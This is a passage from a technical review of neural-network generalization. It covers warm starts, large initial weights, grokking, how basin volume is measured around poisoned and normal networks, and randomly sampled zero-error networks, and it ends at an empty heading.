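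The best remedy seems to depend on the network. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) repeated the warm-start test with 100 epochs on half the data, then 100 on all of it. With an $\ell_2$ penalty, most small warm-started networks did better than fresh ones trained without it, but the penalty gave no advantage for the larger VGG-16. Shrink and perturb worked well on VGG-16, sometimes beating a fresh start, and the paper's own weight-rescaling method did better still.

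*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) applies a similar idea to growing a small language model into a larger one. Early in training, all the warm starts it compares led to faster learning than a fresh start. Only one kept this advantage across model widths. That method shrinks the old weights, fills the new positions with zeros and adds noise. This result concerns training speed, so it isn't evidence that the other warm starts led to bad minima.

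*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes warm-started networks as trapped in a "low-generalization basin", although it finds that loss of plasticity is less of a problem when the data change gradually. In the CIFAR-10 results, a higher learning rate gets the network out of the basin, so "trapped" is too strong a word for them.

### Very large initial weights

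Large starting weights can do much more damage, as Das and colleagues found with ResNet-9. Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020), in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, brought test accuracy down to almost chance level, using true labels and SGD without explicit regularization. Their network has two layers and uses the sine function in place of ReLU:

$$z(x) = W_2 \sin(W_1 x)$$

The entries of $W_1$ were drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the initialization of $W_2$ was left unchanged. The network was wide enough to reach perfect training accuracy every time. As $\sigma$ increased, its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell towards chance, and results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN were similar.

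The reason is that a large $\sigma$ makes the hidden layer treat all images as unrelated. Mehta and colleagues prove that at initialization, with $h$ hidden units, the expected inner product between the hidden outputs for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is at most

$$h\, \exp\left(-\frac{\sigma^2 \|x - x'\|^2}{2}\right)$$

in absolute value. For two inputs at a distance of 10, the exponential is 0.61 when $\sigma = 0.1$ and about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ when $\sigma = 1$. When the hidden outputs are nearly orthogonal, a step that corrects the output weights for one image has almost no effect on any other image. The network can then fit every training image without learning anything useful about the test images. Training doesn't repair the hidden layer either, because the gradients are small compared with such large weights.

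With ReLU, scaling up the first layer only scales up its outputs, so different images do not become unrelated in this way. Test accuracy still fell in these networks but levelled off well above chance. Mehta and colleagues attribute the drop to the effect of larger outputs on the loss function.

### Weight decay after a large start

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark's *Omnigrok* (2022) studied whether weight decay can undo the effect of large initial weights. They trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1,000 MNIST images with the squared loss and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, starting from weights several times their usual size. The network fitted the training images quickly, but its test accuracy improved only much later. *Grokfast* (2024) uses the same setup, with initial weights eight times their usual size and 100,000 training steps.

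*Omnigrok* explains the delay by finding the lowest training loss at each fixed norm of the weights. Plotted against the norm, this training loss is shaped like an L: it is high for small norms and close to zero for all larger ones. The test loss of the same networks is shaped like a U, with its lowest point near some norm $w_c$. From a large start, the network first moves to a nearby perfect fit. The gradient of the loss almost vanishes there, so weight decay does most of the remaining work. If decay of strength $\gamma$ shrinks the norm from $w_0$ as $w(t) \approx w_0 e^{-\gamma t}$, the time it takes to reach $w_c$ is

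$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\gamma}$$

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark checked this formula by training one small network to imitate another on 100 examples, starting from weights of twice the usual size. Without weight decay, the network fitted the examples but did not generalize within 100,000 steps. It generalized slowly with a weight decay of $\gamma = 0.03$ and quickly with $\gamma = 1$. The time to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to $\gamma$, as predicted, while the time to 95% training accuracy did not depend on $\gamma$. Networks whose weights started at half the usual size generalized quickly at every value of $\gamma$.

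More weight decay is not always better. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) varied weight decay and the last layer's learning rate in the MNIST experiment. When both were low, the network only memorized. With higher values it generalized after a delay, and with still higher values it generalized promptly, but when both were high, it failed to learn.

Weight decay is not always necessary either. In *Omnigrok*, a network that predicts a property of molecules from the QM9 dataset started from weights three times their usual size. Its test loss fell sharply after about 10,000 steps without weight decay, which the paper takes as a sign of implicit regularization.

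These delays require unusual settings. On MNIST, a larger training set reduced or removed the delay. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) repeated the MNIST experiment with cross-entropy and produced a delay using only 200 images and initial weights 100 times larger than usual. So large weights can lead to a bad fit on image data, but this is unlikely with the usual initialization scales and dataset sizes.

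### Grokking

The delay can occur with ordinary initial weights when the task is arithmetic. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to complete equations such as $a / b = c$ modulo 97. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about the number's size. It had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. They trained it on half of the 9,312 possible equations.

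With Adam and no weight decay, the transformer's accuracy went through these stages:

| Training steps | Training accuracy | Accuracy on the other equations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | close to 100% | near chance (about 1%) |
| Up to about 100,000 | close to 100% | very little above chance |
| Close to 1,000,000 | close to 100% | close to 100% |

The network thus spent about 99,000 steps fitting its training data while being almost useless on new equations. The loss on those equations rose between about step 100 and step 100,000 before it began to fall again. Anyone who had stopped training at 50,000 steps would have seen no sign that more training would lead to a much better solution.

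The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this in a related task, combining permutations of five objects. When the network trained on around 25–30% of the data, removing one percentage point increased the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make it roughly 5 to 8 times longer. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed to generalize, compared with most other changes they tried. Adding noise to the gradients or weights also helped.

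### Whether a smaller weight norm ends the delay

*Omnigrok* extends its account of large initial weights to arithmetic. While the network memorizes, the norm of its weights rises well above its initial value, then falls when the network generalizes. Fixing the norm at a small value almost eliminated the delay between memorization and generalization. Two theoretical papers, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) and *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), derive the length of this delay from the weight norm.

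A falling weight norm cannot fully explain delayed generalization. If weight decay were the only thing that shrinks the weights, the formula in *Omnigrok* would predict an infinite delay without it, but the transformer in the table above generalized without weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* itself lists contrary results, including networks trained on MNIST and film reviews that generalized late while their norm was rising.

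Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, give another counterexample. Their optimizer, WanD, adds random motion to training and pushes the network away from levels of training loss it has already visited. A one-layer transformer trained with WanD on addition modulo 67 generalized after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, although its weight norm kept growing and reached about 175. With AdamW, they had removed most of the delay by fixing the norm at 30. WanD is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalization, but one success at a high norm shows that a low norm isn't necessary.

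The norm may matter because it affects how much each step changes the network. Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 117, using 20% of the pairs. They periodically rescaled the weights to keep their norm roughly constant, and the network still generalized quickly if the learning rate was high enough. In another test, they trained at a low rate for several hundred thousand steps and then raised it. The network generalized when they raised the rate to 0.01, but not to 0.001. This agrees with their CIFAR-10 results, where a higher rate repaired a warm start.

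But larger steps were not always enough to make a network generalize, since they can move it from one bad fit to another. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, the version with a fixed norm stopped generalizing, and it generalized again only after they applied weight decay to the normalization's scale parameters.

### Whether a barrier causes the delay

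Researchers also disagree about what keeps the network at the bad fit. If a barrier separates memorization from generalization, the network has to cross it by chance. In an earlier theory, Rubin and colleagues compared grokking to a first-order phase transition, such as freezing, which involves such a barrier. Zhang, Shang and colleagues looked for a barrier by estimating how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. They found no bottleneck between the memorizing and generalizing networks, and the training loss did not have to rise on the way.

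Some researchers compare memorization to cooling a liquid so fast that it turns into glass. The molecules stop moving before they can form an ordered crystal, and then rearrange only very slowly. Likewise, the optimizer reduces the training loss so quickly that the gradients almost vanish while the network is still far from a good solution. The network can still reach that solution, but it moves towards it very slowly.

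In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the glass paper, tested this idea by measuring how far the weights moved during training. They trained a one-layer transformer on $x^2 + y$ modulo 67 with AdamW. The average distance each layer moved over 20 epochs fell from about 1 at the start of training to about 0.01 around epoch 100, and to about 0.0001 by epoch 10,000.

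Whenever the network's path through weight space became nearly straight, they then swapped about 1% of the weights at random within each layer, rejecting swaps that raised the loss too much. This shortened the delay substantially, and large random noise had a similar effect. A swap leaves the norm of the weights unchanged, so the swaps themselves did not help by shrinking the weights. But the swaps could have carried the network over a barrier, so the speedup does not rule one out.

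*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) argues that a barrier separates memorization from generalization. It describes the memorizing network as metastable, meaning stable against small disturbances but not large ones, and reports that curvature increases in directions perpendicular to the network's path before the network generalizes. The network took about 30,000 steps to escape memorization at a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 1,000 at 0.01.

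Both sides could be partly right. Zhang, Shang and colleagues considered all weight settings with a given loss and accuracy, while this study followed individual training runs. One run could face steep walls even if many easy routes exist elsewhere. In both accounts, training escapes sooner when the weights move more.

Other accounts differ on where the good solutions lie. *A Stochastic--Geometric Theory of Scaling Laws in Grokking* (2026) assumes that they form a compact core surrounded by memorizing solutions, whereas Zhang, Shang and colleagues find that good solutions fill far more of the weight space. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compared networks with matched norms and concluded that the immediate signal that a network is about to generalize is a change in its internal representations rather than in its norm.

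*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) concludes that grokking still has no unified explanation, and it may not have a single cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a simple model in which grokking can occur without weight decay and argues that similar learning curves can have different causes.

### Comparison with deliberately built minima

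The table compares these cases with the random-label start and the poisoned network of Huang and colleagues. In each row, the two networks have the same architecture and fit the same true labels. Accuracies are in percent.

| Case | Better network | Poorer network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer before grokking, division modulo 97 | near 100 | near 1 | about 99 |
| Poisoned ResNet-18, SVHN | 97.1 | 28.2 | 68.9 |
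| Random-label start, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.8 | 56.0 | 28.8 |
| Large initial weights, ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 58.6 | 26.4 |
| Warm start, ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 with Adam | 41.4 | 35.0 | 6.4 |
| Warm start, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 with SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 | 4.5 |

The warm-started networks generalize a few points worse than freshly initialized ones, but that gap is too small to make them bad global minima. Large initial weights do produce bad global minima. The sine network, for example, performs about as well as guessing on test data. Researchers had to choose these initial weights deliberately, but they did not need any mislabeled training data.

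The memorizing transformer also meets the definition, since it fits its training data almost perfectly and fails on nearly all other examples, while the same architecture can reach almost 100% accuracy on them. Its gap is the largest in the table partly because of the task. *Omnigrok* points out that a network with a poor representation of handwritten digits can still classify most new ones, whereas a network with a poor representation of modular arithmetic can only guess. The transformer is also the only network in the table known to have left its bad fit without a change to the data or training method. Whether that fit counts as bad therefore depends on how long ordinary training lasts. With a limit of 50,000 steps, the memorizing fit would be the normal result.

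Poor test accuracy after a perfect fit is not always a sign of a bad minimum. Power and colleagues also trained transformers on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, and none generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the equations in the training set. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found that for the same formula modulo 67, the most common kind of low-loss network does not generalize, so memorizing is the normal outcome on this task.

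## How much room bad minima take up in weight space

Ordinary training rarely ends at a bad minimum, even though Huang's swiss-roll experiment found one near every saved point on SGD's path. One explanation is that bad minima take up less room in weight space than good ones. If a good solution's weights can change a lot before the training loss rises, while a bad one's can change only a little, training is more likely to find the good one. Researchers have tested this by measuring the region of low training loss around individual networks. Poisoned networks usually have smaller regions than normal ones, but so do some networks that generalize unusually well.

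Wu and colleagues state the explanation in terms of basins of attraction, where a minimum's basin is the set of starting points from which gradient descent ends there. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from four different distributions of random weights, six times each, and the average test accuracy was always between 79.1% and 84.6%. If random starting points almost always lead to good minima, the basins of bad minima must fill almost none of the space that the starting points come from. But this only restates that training works. Explaining why it works requires a measure of basin size that does not depend on where training ends up. Wu and colleagues therefore look at the loss close to each minimum, assuming that large basins are usually flat at the bottom.

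### Volume from curvature

Near a minimum, the loss rises roughly quadratically. If the Hessian has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, moving the weights a distance $v_i$ along each eigenvector raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lambda_i v_i^2$. The region where the rise stays below $\epsilon$ is then an ellipsoid with radii $\sqrt{2\epsilon/\lambda_i}$. If $\omega_n$ is the volume of the $n$-dimensional ball of radius 1, the volume of the ellipsoid is

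$$V = \omega_n \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_i}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log V = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \lambda_i$$

In trained networks, most eigenvalues are close to zero. A few are negative, because training stops before it reaches an exact minimum, and a negative number has no logarithm. Wu and colleagues therefore add up the logarithms of only the $k$ largest eigenvalues. A larger sum means a smaller basin. If each of the 100 largest eigenvalues quadrupled, 100 of the radii would halve and the volume would shrink by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

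Among their small digit classifiers, the networks with low test accuracy had much larger top eigenvalues than those with high test accuracy.

Finding the eigenvalues took too much computation for the much larger ResNet-32, so Wu and colleagues estimated the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, which is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. To estimate it, they measured how much the gradient changed when they moved the weights slightly in 100 random directions. Minima with higher norms again had lower test accuracy. But this norm doesn't measure volume, because a few large eigenvalues dominate it. In two dimensions, a basin with eigenvalues of 1 and 1 has the same area as one with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, but their norms are 1.4 and 100.

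The measure based on top eigenvalues separates very good networks from very bad ones, but Wu and colleagues found it almost useless for telling apart minima with similar test accuracy. They suspect that curvature at a single point gives too rough an estimate of the size of the whole basin.

They also prove a result that helps explain the link between sharpness and poor generalization. For a two-layer network, they measure the complexity of the function $f$ by how fast its output changes with its input $x$, and show that

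$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_x f\|^2 \le \|B\|_F^4 + \|I_c\|_F^2$$

Here $B$ contains the first layer's weights. When the network fits its data, $I_c$ is close to the Hessian with respect to the hidden units' thresholds. If the first layer's weights are small, a complicated function must therefore have a large Hessian. The inequality does not rule out a simple function with a large Hessian, so a sharp minimum may still generalize well.

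### Distance to the edge of the basin

Huang and colleagues measured basins without assuming that the loss is quadratic. They define the basin as the set of points around a minimum where the training loss is below 0.1, a loss at which the network typically assigns a probability of about 0.90 to the correct class. They move from the minimum in a random direction $u$ until the loss reaches 0.1, and record the distance $r(u)$.

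To turn these distances into a volume, we can divide the basin into very thin cones with their tips at the minimum. A cone that covers a small solid angle $d\Omega$ has volume $\frac{1}{n} r(u)^n\, d\Omega$, so the volume of the basin is

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\int r(u)^n\, d\Omega = \omega_n\, \mathbb{E}_u[r(u)^n]$$

The second step replaces the integral with an average over directions. The constant is $\omega_n$ because the formula must give the right volume for a ball of radius 1. In two dimensions, for example, a region that extends 1 unit in half of all directions and 2 units in the other half has area $\pi \cdot (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5\pi$.

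Huang and colleagues varied the poison factor to get minima with different test accuracies, then measured the distance from each minimum to the edge of its basin, averaged over 3,000 random directions. Distances were shorter for minima with lower test accuracy. On SVHN, the basins of good minima had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those of bad ones.

This gap sounds larger than it is, because volume depends on the distance raised to the power $n$. The paper does not give the size of the SVHN network, but the ResNet-18 it describes for CIFAR-10 has 269,722 weights. With that many weights, a gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude means that the distances differ by a factor of

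$$10^{10{,}000/269{,}722} \approx 1.089$$

so the bad basin would be only about 8% narrower than the good one. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If the SVHN network was that large, the difference in width would be only about 0.2%.

Huang and colleagues stress that small differences in width become enormous differences in volume in high dimensions. This affects a random search because the chance of landing in a region depends on its volume. It also makes the volume estimates sensitive to small errors in measuring width. A method that underestimated one basin's width by 8% could create the whole gap in volume.

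They explain the difference in width by the distance between the training points and the decision boundary. Changing the weights moves the boundary. If the boundary runs far from the training points, it can move a long way before the network misclassifies any of them. In a poisoned network it runs close to many of them, so even a small change to the weights causes errors.

They tested this idea by training networks to separate red and blue points arranged in rings, a problem where the best solution takes up little room. When the gap between the rings was wide, training found a circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, a circle would have had to pass very close to every point on the inner rings. SGD instead found irregular boundaries that picked out red points and stayed away from the more numerous blue ones. So a preference for solutions that take up more room can also lead training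 away from the best solution.

### Small basins that generalize well

Fan and colleagues measured basins in a similar way, usually with 500 directions. In their poisoning experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding wrongly labelled examples equal to only about 3% of the training set made the basins noticeably smaller. For some CIFAR-10 networks, a small amount of poison did not shrink the basin, which Fan and colleagues attribute to measurement error and the networks' low test accuracy.

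Fan and colleagues' main contribution is to compare poisoned networks with networks trained on extra, correctly labeled examples, which the earlier experiments did not do. This separates two differences between a poisoned network and a normal one, since the poisoned network generalizes badly and has also had to fit extra examples. They measured all the basins using only the loss on the original small training set, which every network fitted.

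The networks trained with more correct data also had smaller basins, although they generalized much better. The table shows the differences in test accuracy. The smallest training sets contained 0.1% of the data (60 images for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10). The last column shows how basin width changed with the amount of training data when each network was measured on its own training set.

| Network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data | Change in basin width for ten times more data |
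|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 67.5% | 97.7% | −34% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 70.5% | 99.1% | −18% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 19.7% | 52.8% | −54% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 23.0% | 75.5% | −42% |

The widths follow from a power law that Fan and colleagues fitted across three orders of magnitude of dataset size. Its exponent depends strongly on the chosen loss cutoff, so the exact percentages are not very meaningful, but the basins consistently narrow as the dataset grows. Ten times more data would shrink the volume of the fully connected MNIST network's basin by about 43,000 orders of magnitude, so a huge drop in volume is not in itself a sign of poor generalization.

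These results suggest that, among the solutions that fit its training data, ordinary training finds the ones that take up the most room in weight space. Extra examples lead training to smaller basins, whether their labels are right or wrong. Wrong labels shrink the basin more than the same number of correct ones, so most small basins are probably bad, and a few are very good. The network trained on 60 images has a large basin and mediocre test accuracy, but it is not at a bad global minimum, because it does as well as that architecture normally does with 60 images.

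When the training set stayed the same, small batches and sharpness-aware minimization both led to larger basins and somewhat higher test accuracy. Among networks that differed only in their random starting weights, those in larger basins also tended to have higher test accuracy, but the relationship was very noisy.

Two tasks, the swiss roll and arithmetic modulo 97, did not follow the pattern. With enough training data, ordinary training on these tasks found smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. The differences were about as large as the variation between random seeds.

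Grokking is a clearer exception. Fan and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on about a third of the modular equations and measured the volume of its basin throughout training. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose greatly and the basin became much smaller. The basin was already shrinking steadily before test accuracy began to rise. The memorizing solution therefore had a larger basin than the generalizing one. On MNIST, training for much longer changed neither the volume nor the test accuracy by much.

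### Neighbourhoods where behaviour stays the same

Scherlis and Belrose define the region around a network by its behaviour instead of its training loss. They change the weights and compare the new output probabilities $q$ with the original ones, $p$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. A point belongs to the neighbourhood if the average divergence is below 0.01 everywhere on the straight line from the original weights to that point. This test requires no labels and is stricter than requiring low training loss, since a network could keep that loss low while changing its predictions on other images.

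They also replace ordinary volume, which can be infinite, with the probability that a random initialization would land in the neighbourhood. If a pixel is always blank in the data, for example, the weights attached to it can take any value without changing the outputs. The neighbourhood then extends forever in those directions, but the probability of landing in it is still finite. For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate this probability at about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The probability depends on how far the weights are from typical starting values as well as on the size of the neighbourhood, so two neighbourhoods of the same size can have very different probabilities.

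Their analysis also shows that the method of Huang and colleagues nearly always underestimates the volume. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. A random direction is a mixture of all the axes, and the short ones limit it most. The distance to the edge is almost always close to

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1^2} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{10^2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx 1.41$$

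The true volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the radii, $\sqrt{1 \cdot 10} \approx 3.16$, so the estimate is too low by a factor of $(3.16/1.41)^{1000}$, or about 350 orders of magnitude. The formula is still correct on average, but nearly all of that average comes from directions so rare that no realistic sample contains one.

This error can also distort comparisons between basins. A ball of radius 3.16 has the same volume as the ellipsoid, but the method would give the ball a volume 350 orders of magnitude larger. Bad minima have much larger top eigenvalues than good ones, so their basins may be more uneven as well as smaller, and the unevenness alone could make the method underestimate their volume.

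Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, a form of importance sampling. They multiply each random unit vector $u$ by a matrix $P$ with determinant 1 to get $v = Pu$, measure the distance in the direction of $v$, and correct for the stretching:

$$V = \omega_n\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{r(v/\|v\|)}{\|v\|}\right)^n\right]$$

For example, if an ellipse has radii 1 and 4, and $P$ halves the first coordinate and doubles the second, the ratio inside the brackets is 2 for every $u$. A single sample then gives the correct area, $\pi \cdot 2^2 = 4\pi$.

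In a large network, the best $P$ is unknown. Scherlis and Belrose build one from the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already keeps, which indicate how curved the loss is along each weight. They can compare matrices without knowing the true volume. An estimate has at most a $10^{-m}$ chance of being $m$ orders of magnitude too high, so the matrix that gives the highest estimate is almost certainly the most accurate. On a network with 4,810 weights, using only the diagonal of the Hessian helped a lot but using the full Hessian made little difference, which Scherlis and Belrose could not fully explain.

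They then compared a poisoned and a normal ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR-10. At the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller neighbourhood, both with and without the correction. The corrected result matters more because one exceptional direction dominated the uncorrected estimate for the normal network.

For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger neighbourhood. Its neighbourhood became smaller than the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, when its losses on ordinary held-out images and on the poison set diverged sharply. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first slowed the network's learning. Neighbourhoods usually shrink as a network learns, so a large one may only mean that the network has not learned much yet. The same could be true of the large basins that Fan and colleagues found for networks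 trained on 60 images.

To show that the method can detect the poisoned network without test data, Scherlis and Belrose repeated the comparison using only correctly labelled training images, on which the two networks behave alike. This is a promising way to recognize a bad minimum, but it requires a normal network with the same architecture for comparison, and the evidence comes from one kind of network with one kind of poison. Scherlis and Belrose hope such methods will eventually help find backdoors and other hidden behaviour in AI models, but they have not tested this.

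### Rescaling the weights

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known objection to these measurements. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, we can multiply the first layer's weights by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide the second layer's by $\alpha$ without changing the function the network computes. This divides the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the first layer's weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those with respect to the second layer's by $\alpha^2$. By choosing $\alpha$, we can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as we like. Every good minimum therefore has a copy that computes the same function and is sharper than any given bad minimum.

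The rescaling also changes volume, multiplying it by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the first and second layers. For a network with 784 inputs, 256 hidden units and 10 outputs, $n_1 - n_2$ is 198,144, so a rescaling that increases the first layer's weights by 1% enlarges the measured region by about 856 orders of magnitude. Dinh and colleagues also prove that the connected region of low loss around any such minimum has infinite volume, since it includes all the rescaled copies, which makes all these minima equally flat by this definition.

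Fan and colleagues give a small example in which rescaling does not affect their measurement. In the earlier model, whose output is the product $uv$ of two weights, they calculate the area of the region reachable in straight lines from a minimum at $u = b$, $v = 1/b$. If products between 0.8 and 1.2 are allowed, this area is about 0.68 for every $b$. They say it is unclear whether this holds more generally. For two-layer networks, Dinh and colleagues' formula gives the answer. Each layer in the example has one weight, so $n_1 - n_2 = 0$ and the area stays the same. The area would change in networks whose layers have different numbers of weights.

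The usual remedy is filter normalization, which makes each random change proportional to the size of the weights it applies to. If we double a layer's weights, the changes to that layer double too, so the rescaled network reaches the loss cutoff at the same normalized distance. Huang and colleagues used it for their plots of the loss, and Fan and colleagues used it for most of their volumes. Without it, Fan and colleagues' MNIST results varied more but showed the same trends.

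Wu and colleagues reply that the objection matters little in practice, because training starts with small weights and normally ends with small weights, rather than with huge weights in one layer and tiny weights in another. This is a reasonable defence of comparisons between networks that start from the same weights, such as the SVHN pair. It is weaker if poisoning changes the size of the weights, as the larger norms in Neyshabur's confusion-set experiment suggest it can.

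Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its outputs, so a single sharpness value means little on its own. But rescaling does not explain why poisoned networks have smaller basins, because the difference remains under filter normalization, which cancels the effect of rescaling.

### Errors in the measurements

All the direct measurements follow straight lines from the trained weights, so they miss any part of the low-loss region that can only be reached by a curved path. In the product model, the full region is an infinitely long curved strip, and the straight lines reach only a small part of it. Fan and colleagues argue that measuring this local part may be more useful anyway. Networks far apart in the same low-loss region can have very different test accuracies, as happens during grokking, so the volume of the whole region would mix good and bad solutions.

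A more serious problem is that the longest distance almost completely determines the average. With 269,722 weights, a direction in which the basin extends 1% further counts about $10^{1{,}166}$ times as much. An average over 3,000 directions therefore effectively measures only the longest one, and sampling one unusually long direction by chance could reverse a comparison.

Fan and colleagues checked whether luck could explain their results by looking at the individual distances. On MNIST, with the loss measured on 60 images, the network trained on only those images had longer distances than the one trained on all 60,000 by most measures, including the shortest, average and longest distance. The trends were the same with 50 directions as with 500, so luck is unlikely to explain the MNIST results. On the swiss roll, the distances overlapped much more, and changing the loss cutoff could change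 which basin looked larger.

These checks do not rule out the error from uneven basins, which affects nearly every direction in the same way. Scherlis and Belrose's correction reduces that error, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volume.

### One basin or all of them

Even a perfect measurement of one basin's size doesn't show how many such basins there are. If there are enough small basins, together they can fill more of the weight space than a few large ones. Fan and colleagues use this to explain why training sometimes found the smaller basins on the swiss roll and in modular arithmetic. Their explanation may be right, but it makes the volume hypothesis hard to test by measuring individual basins, because a large basin counts as support and a small one can always be explained as one of many.

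A rough count suggests that the number of bad minima could matter as much as the size of their basins. There are $10^{10{,}000}$ ways to assign ten classes to 10,000 test images, and more than $10^{8{,}500}$ times as many of these assignments have 28% accuracy as have 97% accuracy. That ratio is close to the gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between the two basins on SVHN, and it would be larger for the SVHN test set, which has more than 10,000 images. Comparing the sizes of two basins therefore cannot settle whether good or bad solutions take up more room in total, and neither can this count, because many of the assignments may need very unusual weights.

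In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) define the volume hypothesis as a claim about the total volume of all zero-error networks with a given test accuracy. They contrast this with the work of Fan and colleagues and of Scherlis and Belrose on individual regions. Estimating the total volume requires sampling across the weight space instead of around one trained network.

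### What basin size can explain

Scherlis and Belrose give a formula that separates the effect of size from the effect of training. Let $A$ and $B$ be two regions of low training loss, for example one with good networks and one with bad ones. The ratio of the probabilities that training ends in each is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} \cdot \frac{d_A}{d_B}$$

where $\mu_0$ is the probability that the random starting weights already lie in a region, and $d$ is the average factor by which training has increased the density of networks there. At the start, $d_A = d_B = 1$. The volume hypothesis, in the form given here, is that the first ratio still outweighs the second at the end of training.

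The measurements of poisoned networks are evidence only about the first ratio. If that ratio really favours good networks by thousands of orders of magnitude, SGD would have to be extremely biased toward bad minima to reach one often from ordinary starting weights. That would explain why SGD can pass close to many bad minima without ending at one.

But where training ends also depends on where it starts. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the architecture and the true-label loss were the same from both starting points, so each minimum had the same amount of room around it in both cases. Vanilla SGD still ended at a bad minimum when it started from the random-label weights. Those weights barely moved, so the larger basins elsewhere made little difference.

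Size is also an unreliable guide to which of two solutions generalizes better. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks and found that whether flatness leads to good generalization depends on the data and the architecture. In some settings, flatness provably guarantees good generalization. In others, some of the flattest networks generalize poorly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that seek flat minima. In a third group of settings, some of the flattest networks generalize poorly but the algorithms still find ones that generalize well, so something other than flatness must contribute.

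Pakman and colleagues object that volume cannot be a basic explanation of generalization. The training set and the architecture determine each solution's volume, but whether a solution is good also depends on the right answers for new inputs. If those answers changed while the training set stayed the same, every solution would keep its volume, but some good solutions would become bad. An explanation therefore has to account for why the solutions with the most volume tend to match the real world. Pakman and colleagues think this happens because more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, and simple functions often fit real data well. Scherlis and Belrose hold a similar view.

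Grokking complicates this explanation. Fan and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks learned modular arithmetic using simple methods based on its cyclic structure. But their own network moved into a smaller basin as it learned to generalize. A simple function can therefore occupy a small basin, at least when we measure the basin around a single network.

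## What randomly sampled zero-error networks do on test data

If bad global minima take up very little of the weight space, a network drawn at random from all those that fit the training set should generalize well. In small experiments, such networks typically do much better than guessing on test data, but in most comparisons they do clearly worse than networks trained with gradient descent.

### Guess and check

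The simplest way to sample such a network is called guess and check. It draws all the weights at random from a fixed distribution and redraws them until the network makes no training errors. It uses no gradients, so the test accuracy of the resulting networks depends only on the architecture, the weight distribution and the data.

The number of networks that must be sampled to find one with zero training error grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Labeling $n$ two-class examples by coin flip gets them all right with probability $1/2^n$. For 32 examples, that happens about once in 4.3 billion tries. For 30 images in ten classes, random guessing succeeds once in $10^{30}$ tries.

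A real network's outputs depend on its inputs, so its chance of fitting the training data differs from that of random coin flips. A network that happens to pick up a useful feature is far more likely to fit, while one that puts every image in the same class can never fit a training set with both classes. Even so, Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, could only use guess and check with two classes at a time and at most 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10.

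### A dispute over the first results

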